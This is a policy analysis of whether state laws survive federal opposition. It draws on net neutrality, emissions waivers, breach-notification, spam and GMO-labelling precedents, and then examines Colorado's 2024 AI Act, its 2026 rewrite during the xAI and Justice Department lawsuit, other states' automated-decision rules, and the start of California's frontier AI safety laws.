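Berry and colleagues' finding about party turnover probably applies to the states too, since legislators everywhere have less reason to protect laws their opponents passed. That suggests AI laws should be safest where the same party stays in power. But a stable majority can change its mind, particularly about an untested duty that companies are fighting. Colorado Democrats held a trifecta both when they passed the 2024 act and when they rewrote it in 2026.

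The yearly rates carry over less well to state AI laws. Federal programmes mostly spend money, and the people who receive it will defend them, whereas state AI laws mostly impose duties on companies, and the people they protect may never know it. A state trifecta can also change a law more easily than Congress can. Both differences suggest that state legislatures would revise AI laws at a higher rate than the 4 to 5% a year for young federal programmes. The federal figures also exclude the risk of displacement by a higher government, which an estimate for state laws has to include.

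Technology law also needs updating more often than most law, which makes its amendments hard to interpret. As computing power becomes cheaper, the fixed training thresholds in state frontier laws will cover a growing number of ordinary models, and a legislature may raise its threshold to keep the law aimed at the most capable ones. A survival study that treated every amendment as the end of the original law would count that change as a failure, just as it would if the legislature raised the threshold so far that the law covered no one.

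## Earlier state rules that met a federal reversal

Rates of repeal and amendment show how often laws change, but not what protected a particular law. Five earlier disputes between the states and the federal government, over internet access, car emissions, stolen data, junk email and food labels, ended in quite different ways, and most of the outcomes can be explained.

### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking websites, slowing them down or charging for faster delivery. In US law the dispute has mostly been about whether broadband is a "telecommunications service" or an "information service". The FCC can regulate providers of telecommunications services much as it regulates telephone companies, but its powers over information services are much weaker, and courts twice threw out net neutrality rules that the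 agency had based on those weaker powers.

- **2015:** Under Barack Obama, the FCC reclassifies broadband as a telecommunications service and adopts net neutrality rules.
- **December 2017:** Under Donald Trump, the FCC votes to reverse both decisions. Its order also forbids states to bring the repealed rules back.
- **September 2018:** California enacts SB 822, which does exactly that for customers in the state. The Justice Department sues at once, and so do the industry's trade associations. California agrees not to enforce the law while a separate case over the FCC's repeal continues.
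- **October 2019:** In *Mozilla v. FCC*, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC upholds the repeal but strikes down the ban on state rules.
- **February 2021:** The Justice Department, now under Joe Biden, drops its suit, as JURIST's *DOJ drops challenge to California net neutrality law* (2021) reports. A district judge then refuses to block SB 822, and California can enforce it.
- **January 2022:** The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, agrees with the judge. The trade associations give up in May.
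- **April 2024:** Under Biden, the FCC restores the federal rules.
- **January 2025:** The Sixth Circuit, an appeals court based in Ohio, strikes them down.

California won because the FCC, in repealing its own rules, had given up the power it needed to stop the states. The Ninth Circuit explained this in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) using two Supreme Court cases. In one, Congress had given the transportation secretary authority over the size of oil tankers in Puget Sound. The secretary decided not to ban large tankers, and that decision stopped Washington State from banning them. In the other, the FCC tried to override state rules on how telephone companies wrote off the cost of their equipment for local rates, and it lost because Congress had denied it authority over that subject.

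The judges rejected the trade associations' argument that net neutrality was like tanker regulation because the FCC had deliberately chosen light regulation for the whole country. The FCC had left itself without authority to adopt net neutrality rules when it classified broadband as an information service, and its preference for light regulation could not replace that authority. Under the ruling, a federal agency can block state rules only by using a power to regulate that it actually has. The Second Circuit (2024) used the same reasoning to uphold a New York law that caps broadband prices for poorer households.

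The Ninth Circuit decided only whether to block the law during the case, and the associations dismissed their suit in a way that lets them refile. The Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) made California's position safer, although the judges ruled against net neutrality. For decades courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, which is how the FCC won in court both when it adopted the rules and when it repealed them. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so the Sixth Circuit decided the statute's meaning itself and held that broadband is an information service, regardless of who runs the FCC.

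If that holds, a Democratic FCC can't restore the federal rules without Congress, and a Republican one can't use the old telephone powers to override the states. Supporters of the federal rules decided in August 2025 not to appeal to the Supreme Court. The Congressional Research Service's *Stepping In* (2025) concludes that the rulings leave states "largely free" to regulate broadband. Daniel Lyons, a law professor at Boston College, told Communications Daily that the Sixth Circuit had left "a lot of space for intervention at the state level".

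California's net neutrality law survived in court, but the state couldn't enforce it until almost two and a half years after it was signed. Few states followed. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *Net Neutrality 2020 Legislation* counts seven states and Puerto Rico with net neutrality laws or resolutions. The Benton Institute's *Washington State keeps enforcing net neutrality as it hails FCC court loss* counts only four with statutes on how providers manage traffic. Oregon's statute only stops state agencies from buying service from providers that break net neutrality principles. Four years after California acted, no other state had restored everything the FCC had repealed, according to Stanford Law School's *ISPs Drop Legal Fight Against California Net Neutrality Law* (2022).

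Companies also responded differently to the same law. Within weeks of the February 2021 ruling, AT&T stopped favouring its own video services across the whole country, an example of the California effect. In the same month, Verizon ended a similar practice only for Californians.

### Buying a promise not to enforce

The Trump administration has since found a way around the court rulings. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has added a condition to the BEAD broadband grants it runs. The clause, which NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026) reproduces, commits a state not to enforce net neutrality or price rules against any provider that receives a grant. It covers the provider and its affiliates everywhere they operate in the state, for as long as the federal government keeps an interest in the project. If a company received a grant to wire a few rural towns in California,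 the state could not enforce those rules against it in Los Angeles either.

Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford law professor who campaigned for SB 822, urged California to challenge the condition in court before accepting the federal money. In *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* (2026), she wrote that the state would otherwise have to stop enforcing its broadband laws against its biggest providers. In November 2026 California accepted about $1.4 billion but declared that it would stand by its net neutrality law, according to Johnson's *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reported that the NTIA was "not swayed".

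New York has taken a similar position on its price cap. In May the state's broadband office had not yet signed its grant agreements, and a spokesperson told Broadband Breakfast that providers must follow all applicable laws, including the cap (*NTIA to BEAD Winners*, 2026).

California's experience bears on the threat to use BEAD against state AI laws. Some analysts had expected the state to be rich enough to refuse broadband money, but it did not refuse. Whether it has given up its law now depends on what it agreed to in a contract. If California enforces SB 822 against a provider with a grant, it risks the grant. If it doesn't, the law will stay on the books with much less effect. A friendlier administration could decide not to hold the state to those terms, so the law's practical force may once again depend on who is president.

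### Vehicle emissions

Federal law generally forbids states from setting their own emission standards for new cars. California is the exception because it was regulating air pollution about a decade before the federal government was, according to court papers in *California v. U.S. Env't Prot. Agency*. The state can set stricter standards if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants it a waiver, and other states may then copy them.

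The EPA under Obama granted California a waiver in 2013 for a package of rules known as Advanced Clean Cars. In September 2019 the agency under Trump withdrew the parts of the waiver covering greenhouse gases and electric vehicles, and in March 2022 the agency under Biden restored them. California's legislature changed nothing in those nine years, but the state lost its power to enforce those rules, regained it, and would presumably have lost it again in 2025.

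Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW did not wait for the outcome. In 2019 they agreed with California to meet nationwide emission targets close to the old federal ones, and Volvo joined them later. The agreements kept part of the policy going while California had no waiver, but only for companies that chose to sign.

In 2025 Republicans challenged California's waivers through Congress instead, using the Congressional Review Act because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate. By then Biden's EPA had approved waivers for three newer sets of rules. The most important required electric vehicles to make up 35% of new cars sold in California in 2026 and 100% in 2035, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025).

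The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its procedures, had found that the act did not cover waivers, according to a campaign group's statement, *Senate Parliamentarian Confirms California Clean Vehicle Waivers Not Subject to Congressional Review*. The Senate passed the resolutions anyway, and Trump signed all three on June 12, 2025. California and ten other states sued the same day, as Climate Case Chart's *California v. United States* shows. They argue that a waiver is not a rule, so Congress could not use the act to strike it down.

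These resolutions are much harder to undo than the 2019 withdrawal. The National Law Review notes that they purport to cancel the waivers as though the waivers had never taken effect. The Congressional Review Act also bars similar rules, so a future Democratic EPA could not simply grant the waivers again. Unless the states win in court, restoring the waivers would probably take a new statute.

In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four older waivers, one from 2009, for the same treatment. Federal judge Beryl Howell blocked the move on September 2 (Shepardson, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*, Reuters, 2026). California again argued that waivers are not regulations (*Judge Bars EPA Effort to Send California Vehicle Emissions Rules to Congress*, Insurance Journal, 2026). The administration appealed within two weeks. It has reason to hurry because the resolutions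 need majorities in both chambers and Republicans lose control of Congress in January.

California lost its car rules because they needed federal permission, which any EPA that disliked them could withdraw. Every state that had copied the rules lost them at the same time. No state AI law depends on such permission. But if Congress barred states from regulating AI developers unless a federal agency approved, their laws would be as vulnerable as California's car rules, even though the federal act would look like a compromise.

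### Data breach notification

In 2002, California also passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when someone steals their personal data. It took effect in July 2003, and no other state copied it for more than a year.

The change came in February 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that criminals posing as legitimate customers had bought personal records. It wrote to about 35,000 Californians because California law required it to. Officials elsewhere asked about their own residents, and ChoicePoint then notified roughly 110,000 more people in other states. About twenty states passed breach laws that year, and most of the others did within the next four. The last were Kentucky in 2014, New Mexico in 2017, and South Dakota and Alabama in March 2018.

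The breach laws spread under George W. Bush, Obama and Trump, in states run by either party. They never faced a federal reversal, because Congress never passed a general breach law that a later government could undo. Congress did require notice for health records in 2009, and bank regulators issued their own guidance, but each covers a single industry. This case shows that fifty states can adopt the same basic duty without a federal rule to copy, but it can't show that state laws withstand a hostile president.

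The state laws became alike only in part. All fifty require notice, and all cover a person's name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, or an account number with the code that opens it. These items made up California's original list. Some states added medical records, fingerprints or passwords.

Deadlines varied far more. By a rough count, the position at the end of 2018 was as follows.

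| Deadline for telling the people affected | States |
| --- | --- |
| No fixed number of days, usually "without unreasonable delay" | 33 |
| 30 days | 2 |
| 45 days | 11 |
| 60 days | 3 |
| 90 days | 1 |

A simple measure of likeness is the chance that two states picked at random have the same rule. For the duty to notify, it is 100%. For the deadline it is

(33×32 + 2×1 + 11×10 + 3×2) / (50×49) = 48%

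and most of that comes from pairs of states that had set no number at all. Among the 17 that had, the chance is 43%. So after sixteen years the states had converged on the duty and only loosely on the details. Since then the details have moved towards stricter rules. Washington State cut its limit from 45 days to 30, and New York and California, which had no number in 2018, have both adopted 30 days.

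From 2005 onwards, companies asked Congress to replace the patchwork of state breach laws with a single national law. Members of both parties introduced bills, many of which would have overridden state laws, but none passed. In July 2015, 47 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders asking them not to preempt state breach laws. By then nearly every state had such a law and an official responsible for enforcing it, which gave the laws defenders that the first state law on a subject lacks.

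### Spam and food labels

Congress can end a state rule quickly when its members agree. In September 2003 California passed the country's strictest law on junk email. Advertisers would need a person's consent before sending commercial email, unless they already had a business relationship, and recipients could sue for $1,000 a message. The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2004.

Marketers did not want to ask permission first, and California's deadline gave them and their allies in Congress a reason to finish a federal bill that had been stuck for years. The Senate passed the CAN-SPAM Act by 97 votes to 0, and Bush signed it on December 16, 2003. The act lets a business email anyone until that person asks it to stop, and it overrides state laws written specifically for commercial email. It took effect on the same day that California's law would have, so California's consent requirement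 never applied.

More than thirty states had some kind of spam law when Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in 2003. Congress left them only the power to punish falsity and deception, and courts have since disagreed about how much that covers. In *Gordon v. Virtumundo* (2009), the Ninth Circuit read the exception narrowly and threw out claims about incomplete sender information under Washington State's law. Two years later, in *Hypertouch v. ValueClick*, a California appeals court read it more broadly and let people sue over deceptive emails without proving every element of fraud. States still have spam laws, but they can use them for only a small part of what California wanted.

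Vermont required manufacturers to state on the label when a food was made with genetic engineering. Governor Peter Shumlin signed the law in May 2014, and it took effect on July 1, 2016, but lasted only four weeks. Connecticut and Maine had passed similar laws, but neither ever took effect because both required enough nearby states to act first.

Food manufacturers sued Vermont over its labelling law, and in April 2015 a federal judge refused to suspend it. They eventually had more success in Congress. A bill to block state labelling laws and leave disclosure voluntary passed the House in 2015 but failed in the Senate in March 2016. Meanwhile, Campbell's and General Mills prepared to label their products nationally, because separate packaging for a state of about 625,000 people made no sense. A compromise then passed the Senate by 63 votes to 30, and Obama signed it on July 29, 2016.

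The compromise replaced Vermont's duty with a federal one. The ban on state labeling rules applied at once, but the federal duty needed regulations, which the Agriculture Department finished in December 2018 under a different president. Companies did not have to comply until January 2022, so for five and a half years no government in the United States could make a company label these foods.

The federal duty was also weaker. Companies could use a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone instead of words. The regulations mostly exempted refined ingredients such as sugar and oil when tests could not detect modified genetic material, although Vermont's law had covered them. Trump's officials wrote these regulations under a law that Obama had signed. A federal AI statute that blocked state rules as soon as it was signed and left an agency to write the replacement would carry the same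 risk.

### Why Congress acted on some and not others

Congress has overridden widely adopted state laws, including spam rules in more than thirty states. Companies' desire for uniform rules doesn't explain much about which laws Congress overrides, because they wanted a national data breach law as badly as they wanted national rules on spam and labels, and Congress never passed the breach law.

Two other differences look more promising. First, California's consent rule and Vermont's label both threatened sales directly and were due to take effect soon enough to frighten a whole industry. Breach notices cost money and embarrass companies, but only after a breach, and no single state's deadline forced a response. Second, Congress offered federal rules in exchange for the state spam and labelling laws, and members could vote for these rules as consumer protection, however weak they were. The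 failed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws offered no such rule.

Neither statute followed a change of president. Bush signed one late in his third year and Obama signed the other in his last year, both with Republicans controlling Congress. Divided government under Obama did not protect Vermont's law, so it may not protect state AI laws either when Democrats take over Congress in January 2027.

This explanation was fitted to five cases after the fact. The cases were chosen because they ended differently, so although Congress ended two of the five rules outright, 40% is not an estimate of the risk to an AI law. All five are famous, so the list leaves out bills that failed with little notice. California is at the centre of four, so they are weak evidence about smaller states. The cases also differ in industry, decade, courts and other ways, which makes it impossible to isolate one cause.

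Dependence on federal permission is probably the best-supported factor in whether a state rule lasts, because the same emissions rule lost and regained force as presidents changed. However, the two most recent emissions disputes are still in court.

| Case | Did the state need federal permission? | Did Congress act? | How many states | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Net neutrality | No | No; an agency set conditions on grants | 7, of which 4 had statutes on traffic management | Enforceable in California since 2021; grant condition in dispute |
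| Vehicle emissions | Yes | Yes, three resolutions in 2025 | California and at least 10 that copied it | Lost in 2019, restored in 2022; newer rules cancelled in 2025, with lawsuits pending |
| Data breach notification | No | No general law | All 50 by 2018 | All in force; the same core duty, with different deadlines |
| Spam | No | Yes, in 2003 | More than 30 with some law | California's consent rule never took effect; bans on deception survive |
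| Labels on modified food | No | Yes, in 2016 | 3, of which only Vermont's took effect | In force for four weeks, then replaced by a weaker federal rule |

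## Colorado and the laws on automated decisions

Colorado's legislature replaced the state's 2024 AI Act in May 2026, removing its main duties before any company had to comply. The act had needed no federal permission, and Congress never overrode it. The replacement came five weeks after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state, and less than three weeks after the Justice Department joined the suit. That timing makes Colorado the best available test of whether federal pressure can change what a state AI law requires. But the governor and the act's Senate sponsor had been promising to change the act since June 2024, when Joe Biden was still president.

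### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered any AI system that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident. These decisions concerned education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The act targeted "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as age, race, sex or disability. The word "impact" extended the definition to disparate impact, the theory that Donald Trump later told federal agencies to stop using.

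If a software company sold an employer in Denver a program that ranked job applicants, the company was the "developer" and the employer was the "deployer". Both had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination.

The software company also had to give the employer documents on the program's uses and limits, its training data, and how the company had tested it for bias. If the company learned that the program had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew of. The employer had to run a risk management programme modelled on a recognised standard, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It had to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of any major change to the software. It also had to tell applicants about the program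 before using it, and give rejected applicants the main reasons, a chance to correct their data and a chance to appeal.

The act did not require equal results for every group. If a company had taken the listed steps, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

### Two years of doubts

Legislators passed the act on the last day of the session. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Jared Polis to veto it, arguing that legislators had rushed it through without working out which gaps in existing law it was meant to fill. Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). In a letter quoted in Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*, he called it a "complex compliance regime" and urged legislators to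 improve it significantly before it took effect. A week after the signing, a group of trade associations told Polis that most of their concerns remained unaddressed, according to AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024).

On June 13, 2024, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the act's Senate sponsor, Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, signed a joint letter from the State of Colorado (2024) promising to revise it. Local businesses had warned them that a very broad definition of AI, combined with duties to disclose things in advance, could impose prohibitive costs. The three promised to

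- narrow the definition to the riskiest systems,
- put the duties on developers instead of small companies that use AI inside software they buy,
- replace advance disclosure with investigations by the attorney general after the fact,
- make the consumer's right of appeal a right to complain to the attorney general, and
- consider other ways to attract technology companies.

They also agreed that a patchwork of state laws was a problem, and wrote that Colorado had meant to show the federal government that states wanted a national framework. They did not offer in the letter to drop the duty to prevent discrimination.

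The legislature took almost two more years to change anything in the act except its start date. Amendments failed in the 2025 regular session. A special session that summer only postponed the start to June 30, 2026, and Polis convened a working group to draft a replacement, according to DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*. Polis also supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), while Weiser and other attorneys general opposed it. If Congress had passed the moratorium, it would probably have stopped Colorado from enforcing the act that Polis had signed.

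### xAI and the Justice Department sue

xAI sued Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, which summarises the case and reproduces its docket, counts six constitutional claims, covering free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI's free speech argument was that the act would force developers to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", a line that Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes.

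The Justice Department joined the case on April 24 with a complaint based on the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts when a government may treat people differently by race or sex. The department argued that the act made companies monitor results for differences between groups, even if no court had found anything unlawful. Because some differences will always appear, it said, companies afraid of liability would adjust their systems until the groups' results were equal, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". It also objected to an exemption for AI used only to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

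The objection to the exemption has a firmer basis than the calibration argument, because the exemption was in the act's text and the calibration argument depends on a prediction about how companies would behave. Suppose the Denver employer's program shortlists 60 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women. The employer could check whether the program's criteria matter for the job, drop one that doesn't, or set a lower pass mark for women. Only the lower pass mark treats applicants differently by sex, and federal law has banned separate pass marks on employment tests since 1991. Colorado required the employer to look for the problem but not to lower the pass mark for women. No judge has ruled on either argument.

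The court let the department into the case the day it asked, and Colorado did not object. The judge relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lets the federal government join any equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, the intervention appeared to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's December 2025 order. But the department didn't need the order to intervene, and revoking the order would not end the suit. A later Justice Department could drop its claim, as Biden's did in the net neutrality case against California, but xAI could continue alone.

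Weiser then joined all the other parties in asking for a pause, giving up enforcement for the time being although no court had ruled against him. On April 27 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung ordered him not to investigate or bring any case over violations of the act until 14 days after a ruling on an injunction that xAI planned to request. Even after that date, Weiser cannot pursue violations that occurred before it. The order also covered any replacement the legislature passed that session, so the parties evidently expected one.

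The House passed the replacement 57 to 6 on May 9 (PPC Land, *Colorado passes SB 26-189*, 2026), and Polis signed it on May 14.

### The two laws compared

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning software that uses personal data to produce scores, rankings or recommendations about people. The bill applies when that output "materially influences" a decision in nearly all the fields the 2024 act covered, but not in legal services.

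| Duty | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | None of its own; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management programme | Deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Every year, and within 90 days of a major change | None |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Developer's documents for the deployer | Uses, limits, training data and tests for bias | Uses, limits, training data and instructions for human review |
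| Notice before a decision | To the person affected | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a bad outcome | Main reasons, the AI's part in them, types and sources of data | The software's role, within 30 days; types and sources of data on request |
| Correct personal data | Yes | Yes, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
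| Chance to fix a violation | A defence for companies that found and fixed it themselves | Usually 60 days after a warning, until 2030 |

Under the new law, a woman rejected for the Denver job can find out that software ranked her, correct a wrong date on her record and ask for a person to review the decision. But the employer doesn't have to check whether the software ranks women lower than men.

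EPIC objected to the loss of the safety and testing duties, but PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. The law's text partly supports that description. The person reviewing a decision must be trained, have the power to overturn it, and not simply defer to the software. A seriously worse price or rate of pay can count as a bad outcome, as can an outright refusal. Developers and deployers can no longer use contracts to shift their own liability for discrimination onto each other, with one exception for developers whose customers misuse the software.

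These gains help people who complain, but they don't replace the duties in the 2024 act, which never took effect and would have applied to every system whether or not anyone complained.

### Why the legislature rewrote it

Industry lobbying, the governor's doubts and the act's drafting problems were all on record by June 2024, seven months before Trump took office. Together they explain most of what happened, but they are hard to separate because Polis's complaints and the promises in the joint letter largely repeated what businesses had told him. The risk programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general were the kind of advance paperwork the letter had promised to remove.

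But the 2026 law is stronger in two respects than what the state's leaders had offered business in their letter two years earlier. Deployers of every size still have to give notices and explanations, although the leaders had promised to focus on developers. People also kept a right to human review, which the leaders had proposed to reduce to a right to complain.

The legislature went further than the letter on one point, deleting the duty to use reasonable care against discrimination, which was the main target of both xAI and the Justice Department. If federal pressure changed the content of the law, it most likely did so here. But drafters might have dropped the duty for a more ordinary reason. A company earned the presumption of reasonable care through the risk programme and impact assessment, so without them the duty would have become vaguer and more frightening to business.

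The timing is also mixed evidence on whether the suit caused the rewrite. Doubts about the act had led only to a delay, but the legislature agreed on a rewrite within five weeks of the suit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) credits both the suit and extensive pushback from industry. But the June 30 start date was also approaching, and legislators could build on the working group's draft. After April 27, the suit made a rewrite somewhat less urgent, because Weiser could not enforce the old act on June 30.

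The replacement's sponsors don't appear to have acted only under threat. Rodriguez led both bills in the Senate, and all three House sponsors of the 2024 act put their names to its replacement. Seven Republican senators did too, although the 2024 act had only Democratic sponsors. Sponsorship doesn't show how willingly the original sponsors agreed to the replacement.

Colorado would probably have cut back its law under any president. The federal suit probably affected the timing, and it may be why the state dropped the discrimination duty. Getting a state to remove a law should take a much larger threat than stopping it from passing one, but only if legislators value the law they have. Colorado's leaders had been trying to change theirs for two years, so a small threat would have been enough.

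The rewrite did not end the federal attention either. In July 2026, a federal proposal against state AI laws still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the legislature had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). A concession may not end a state's dispute with the federal government.

### The rules and the lawsuit in late 2026

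The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Weiser has until then to adopt the rules that go with it. His office published a draft on August 11 and a revised draft on October 6, and held a hearing on October 26. It had not published final rules by the date of the hearing.

Much of the law's practical strength depends on these rules, because legislators left it to the attorney general to clarify when software "materially influences" a decision. The revised draft would presume influence whenever the decision-maker reviewed the software's output on a person and the decision agreed with it. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would cover a recruiter who reads an application carefully and happens to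 agree with the software, though the employer could rebut it with evidence of independent review.

The presumption seems reasonable to me only if that evidence is easy to keep.

 Without a presumption, an employer could avoid the law by having someone approve every ranking and say that the ranking made no difference.

EPIC has the opposite complaint, that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, from a law firm that advises employers, says the August draft goes well beyond the statute, for instance on what employers must tell rejected applicants and who may review a decision. So the attorney general may restore a little of the strength that legislators removed, but a later attorney general could rewrite the rules without a legislative vote.

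As of November 16, the only entry on the lawsuit's docket since April was a lawyer's withdrawal. Davis Wright Tremaine expected xAI to file for an injunction by June 11, reading the deadline as 28 days after the new law, but the judge's order sets it at 28 days after final adoption of the rules.

The order therefore delays enforcement well beyond January 1. Suppose Weiser adopts the rules on December 31 and xAI files on the last permitted day, January 28. If the judge refuses the injunction on March 31, the protected period ends on April 14. A company that broke the law the next day and got a warning immediately would have 60 days to fix the problem, so the first ordinary case could not come before mid-June 2027. If the judge grants the injunction, the first case could come much later.

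Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. The legislature gave the office $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time post. Attorney General Weiser's office has told businesses that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjust. That promise doesn't bind later decisions, as Crenshaw complains, and term limits require Weiser to leave office in January 2027.

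From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many companies failed to fix a violation in time. Other states will then be able to learn from Colorado's enforcement record as well as its political troubles.

### Illinois, California and Connecticut

Illinois took a simpler approach that requires no risk programme or impact assessment. HB 3773, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in August 2024, amended the state's Human Rights Act. It bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers or applicants on protected grounds, and from using zip codes as a proxy for those grounds. Employers must also tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing. Workers can complain to the state's human rights department and later go to court.

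The Illinois law took effect on schedule on January 1, 2026, three weeks after Trump's order. It covers only employment, but there it bans discriminatory effects outright, which makes it stricter than Colorado's replacement. The Illinois law has no diversity exemption for the Justice Department to challenge, but part of the department's argument would still apply, because an employer that fears liability for unequal effects has the same reason to adjust its results.

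California has regulated mostly through agencies. Since October 2025, its civil rights regulations have spelled out how existing employment discrimination law applies to automated systems. Its privacy agency has also written rules on automated decisions, and those rules begin to apply on the same day as Colorado's new law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two.

California's privacy rules apply only to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and only to software that substantially replaces human judgement. Colorado covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits, and software that only assists human judgement. A small landlord in Denver who considers a software score for a tenant before deciding is probably covered, but a similar landlord in Fresno is not. Where California's rules apply, they usually give people more rights. Businesses must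 let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it, with some exceptions.

Broader bills have repeatedly failed in California. A 2024 bill, AB 2930, would have required impact assessments and banned algorithmic discrimination, but it did not pass before the session ended. A similar bill, AB 1018, stalled in the Senate in September 2025. The next month Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have required notice and human review when employers used software to discipline or fire workers. The privacy agency also narrowed its draft rules in 2025 after Newsom and business groups objected. None of this involved a federal lawsuit, which strengthens the case that Colorado's law would have shrunk without one.

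Connecticut's Senate passed bills like Colorado's in 2024 and 2025, but both died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont opposed them. In 2026 the state enacted a different law, the CART Act. Since October 1, employers have had to disclose in their official mass-layoff notices whether AI played a part, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

### Did broad discrimination laws collapse in 2026?

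One reading of 2026 is that broad discrimination laws collapsed while narrower rules grew. These states mostly bear that out, with two qualifications.

Colorado's was the only broad law of its kind that any state had enacted, and now no state has one. Most of the failures came before 2026. Besides the bills that failed in Connecticut and California, Virginia's legislature passed a bill similar to Colorado's law, which the Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed in March 2025. Texas began with a comparable bill, but the version enacted in June 2025 bans only intentional discrimination. These failures all came before Trump's December order, and many of them came under Democratic governors.

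The other qualification is that "narrower" can mean fewer fields or weaker duties.

| Law | Fields covered | Bans discriminatory effects? | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Eight | Required reasonable care to prevent them | Never |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Seven | No, left to existing law | From January 2027 |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Employment | Yes | Since January 2026 |
| Texas HB 149 | Many | No, only intentional discrimination | Since January 2026 |
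| California privacy rules | Five | No, left to existing law | From January 2027 |

Illinois kept a strong duty in one field, while Texas and Colorado dropped theirs but still cover many fields. If other states follow Illinois, protection against discriminatory software could still spread one field at a time. If they follow Colorado, people will learn more about automated decisions, but companies will have little new reason to test for bias.

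Illinois and California also attached their rules to laws that already had an agency, court decisions and groups ready to defend them. Colorado's 2024 act created new duties under a new definition of discrimination, and businesses were fighting it before anyone had benefited from it. This comparison is only suggestive because it covers so few states, and a free-standing law can take effect on time if its duties are light enough, as Texas's did.

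## The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois

While Colorado was cutting back its law on automated decisions, three other states enacted nearly identical laws on the most capable AI models. California's governor signed the first in September 2025, New York's the second that December, and Illinois's the third in July 2026. The New York and Illinois governors signed theirs after Donald Trump's order against state AI laws. The laws' shared text grew out of a much stricter California bill that never became law.

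### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, and existing models trained further with at least a tenth of that computation and cost. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, the bill would also have put duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power, which would have had to identify their customers. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome.

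Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report emphasised transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that report. An analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor", and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

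SB 53's lighter duties are a better explanation for Newsom's signature than his stated objection to SB 1047. Like SB 1047, the new law starts at 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. An earlier draft would have partly met his objection by having the attorney general propose rules for smaller developers that turned out to be dangerous, but legislators removed that provision.

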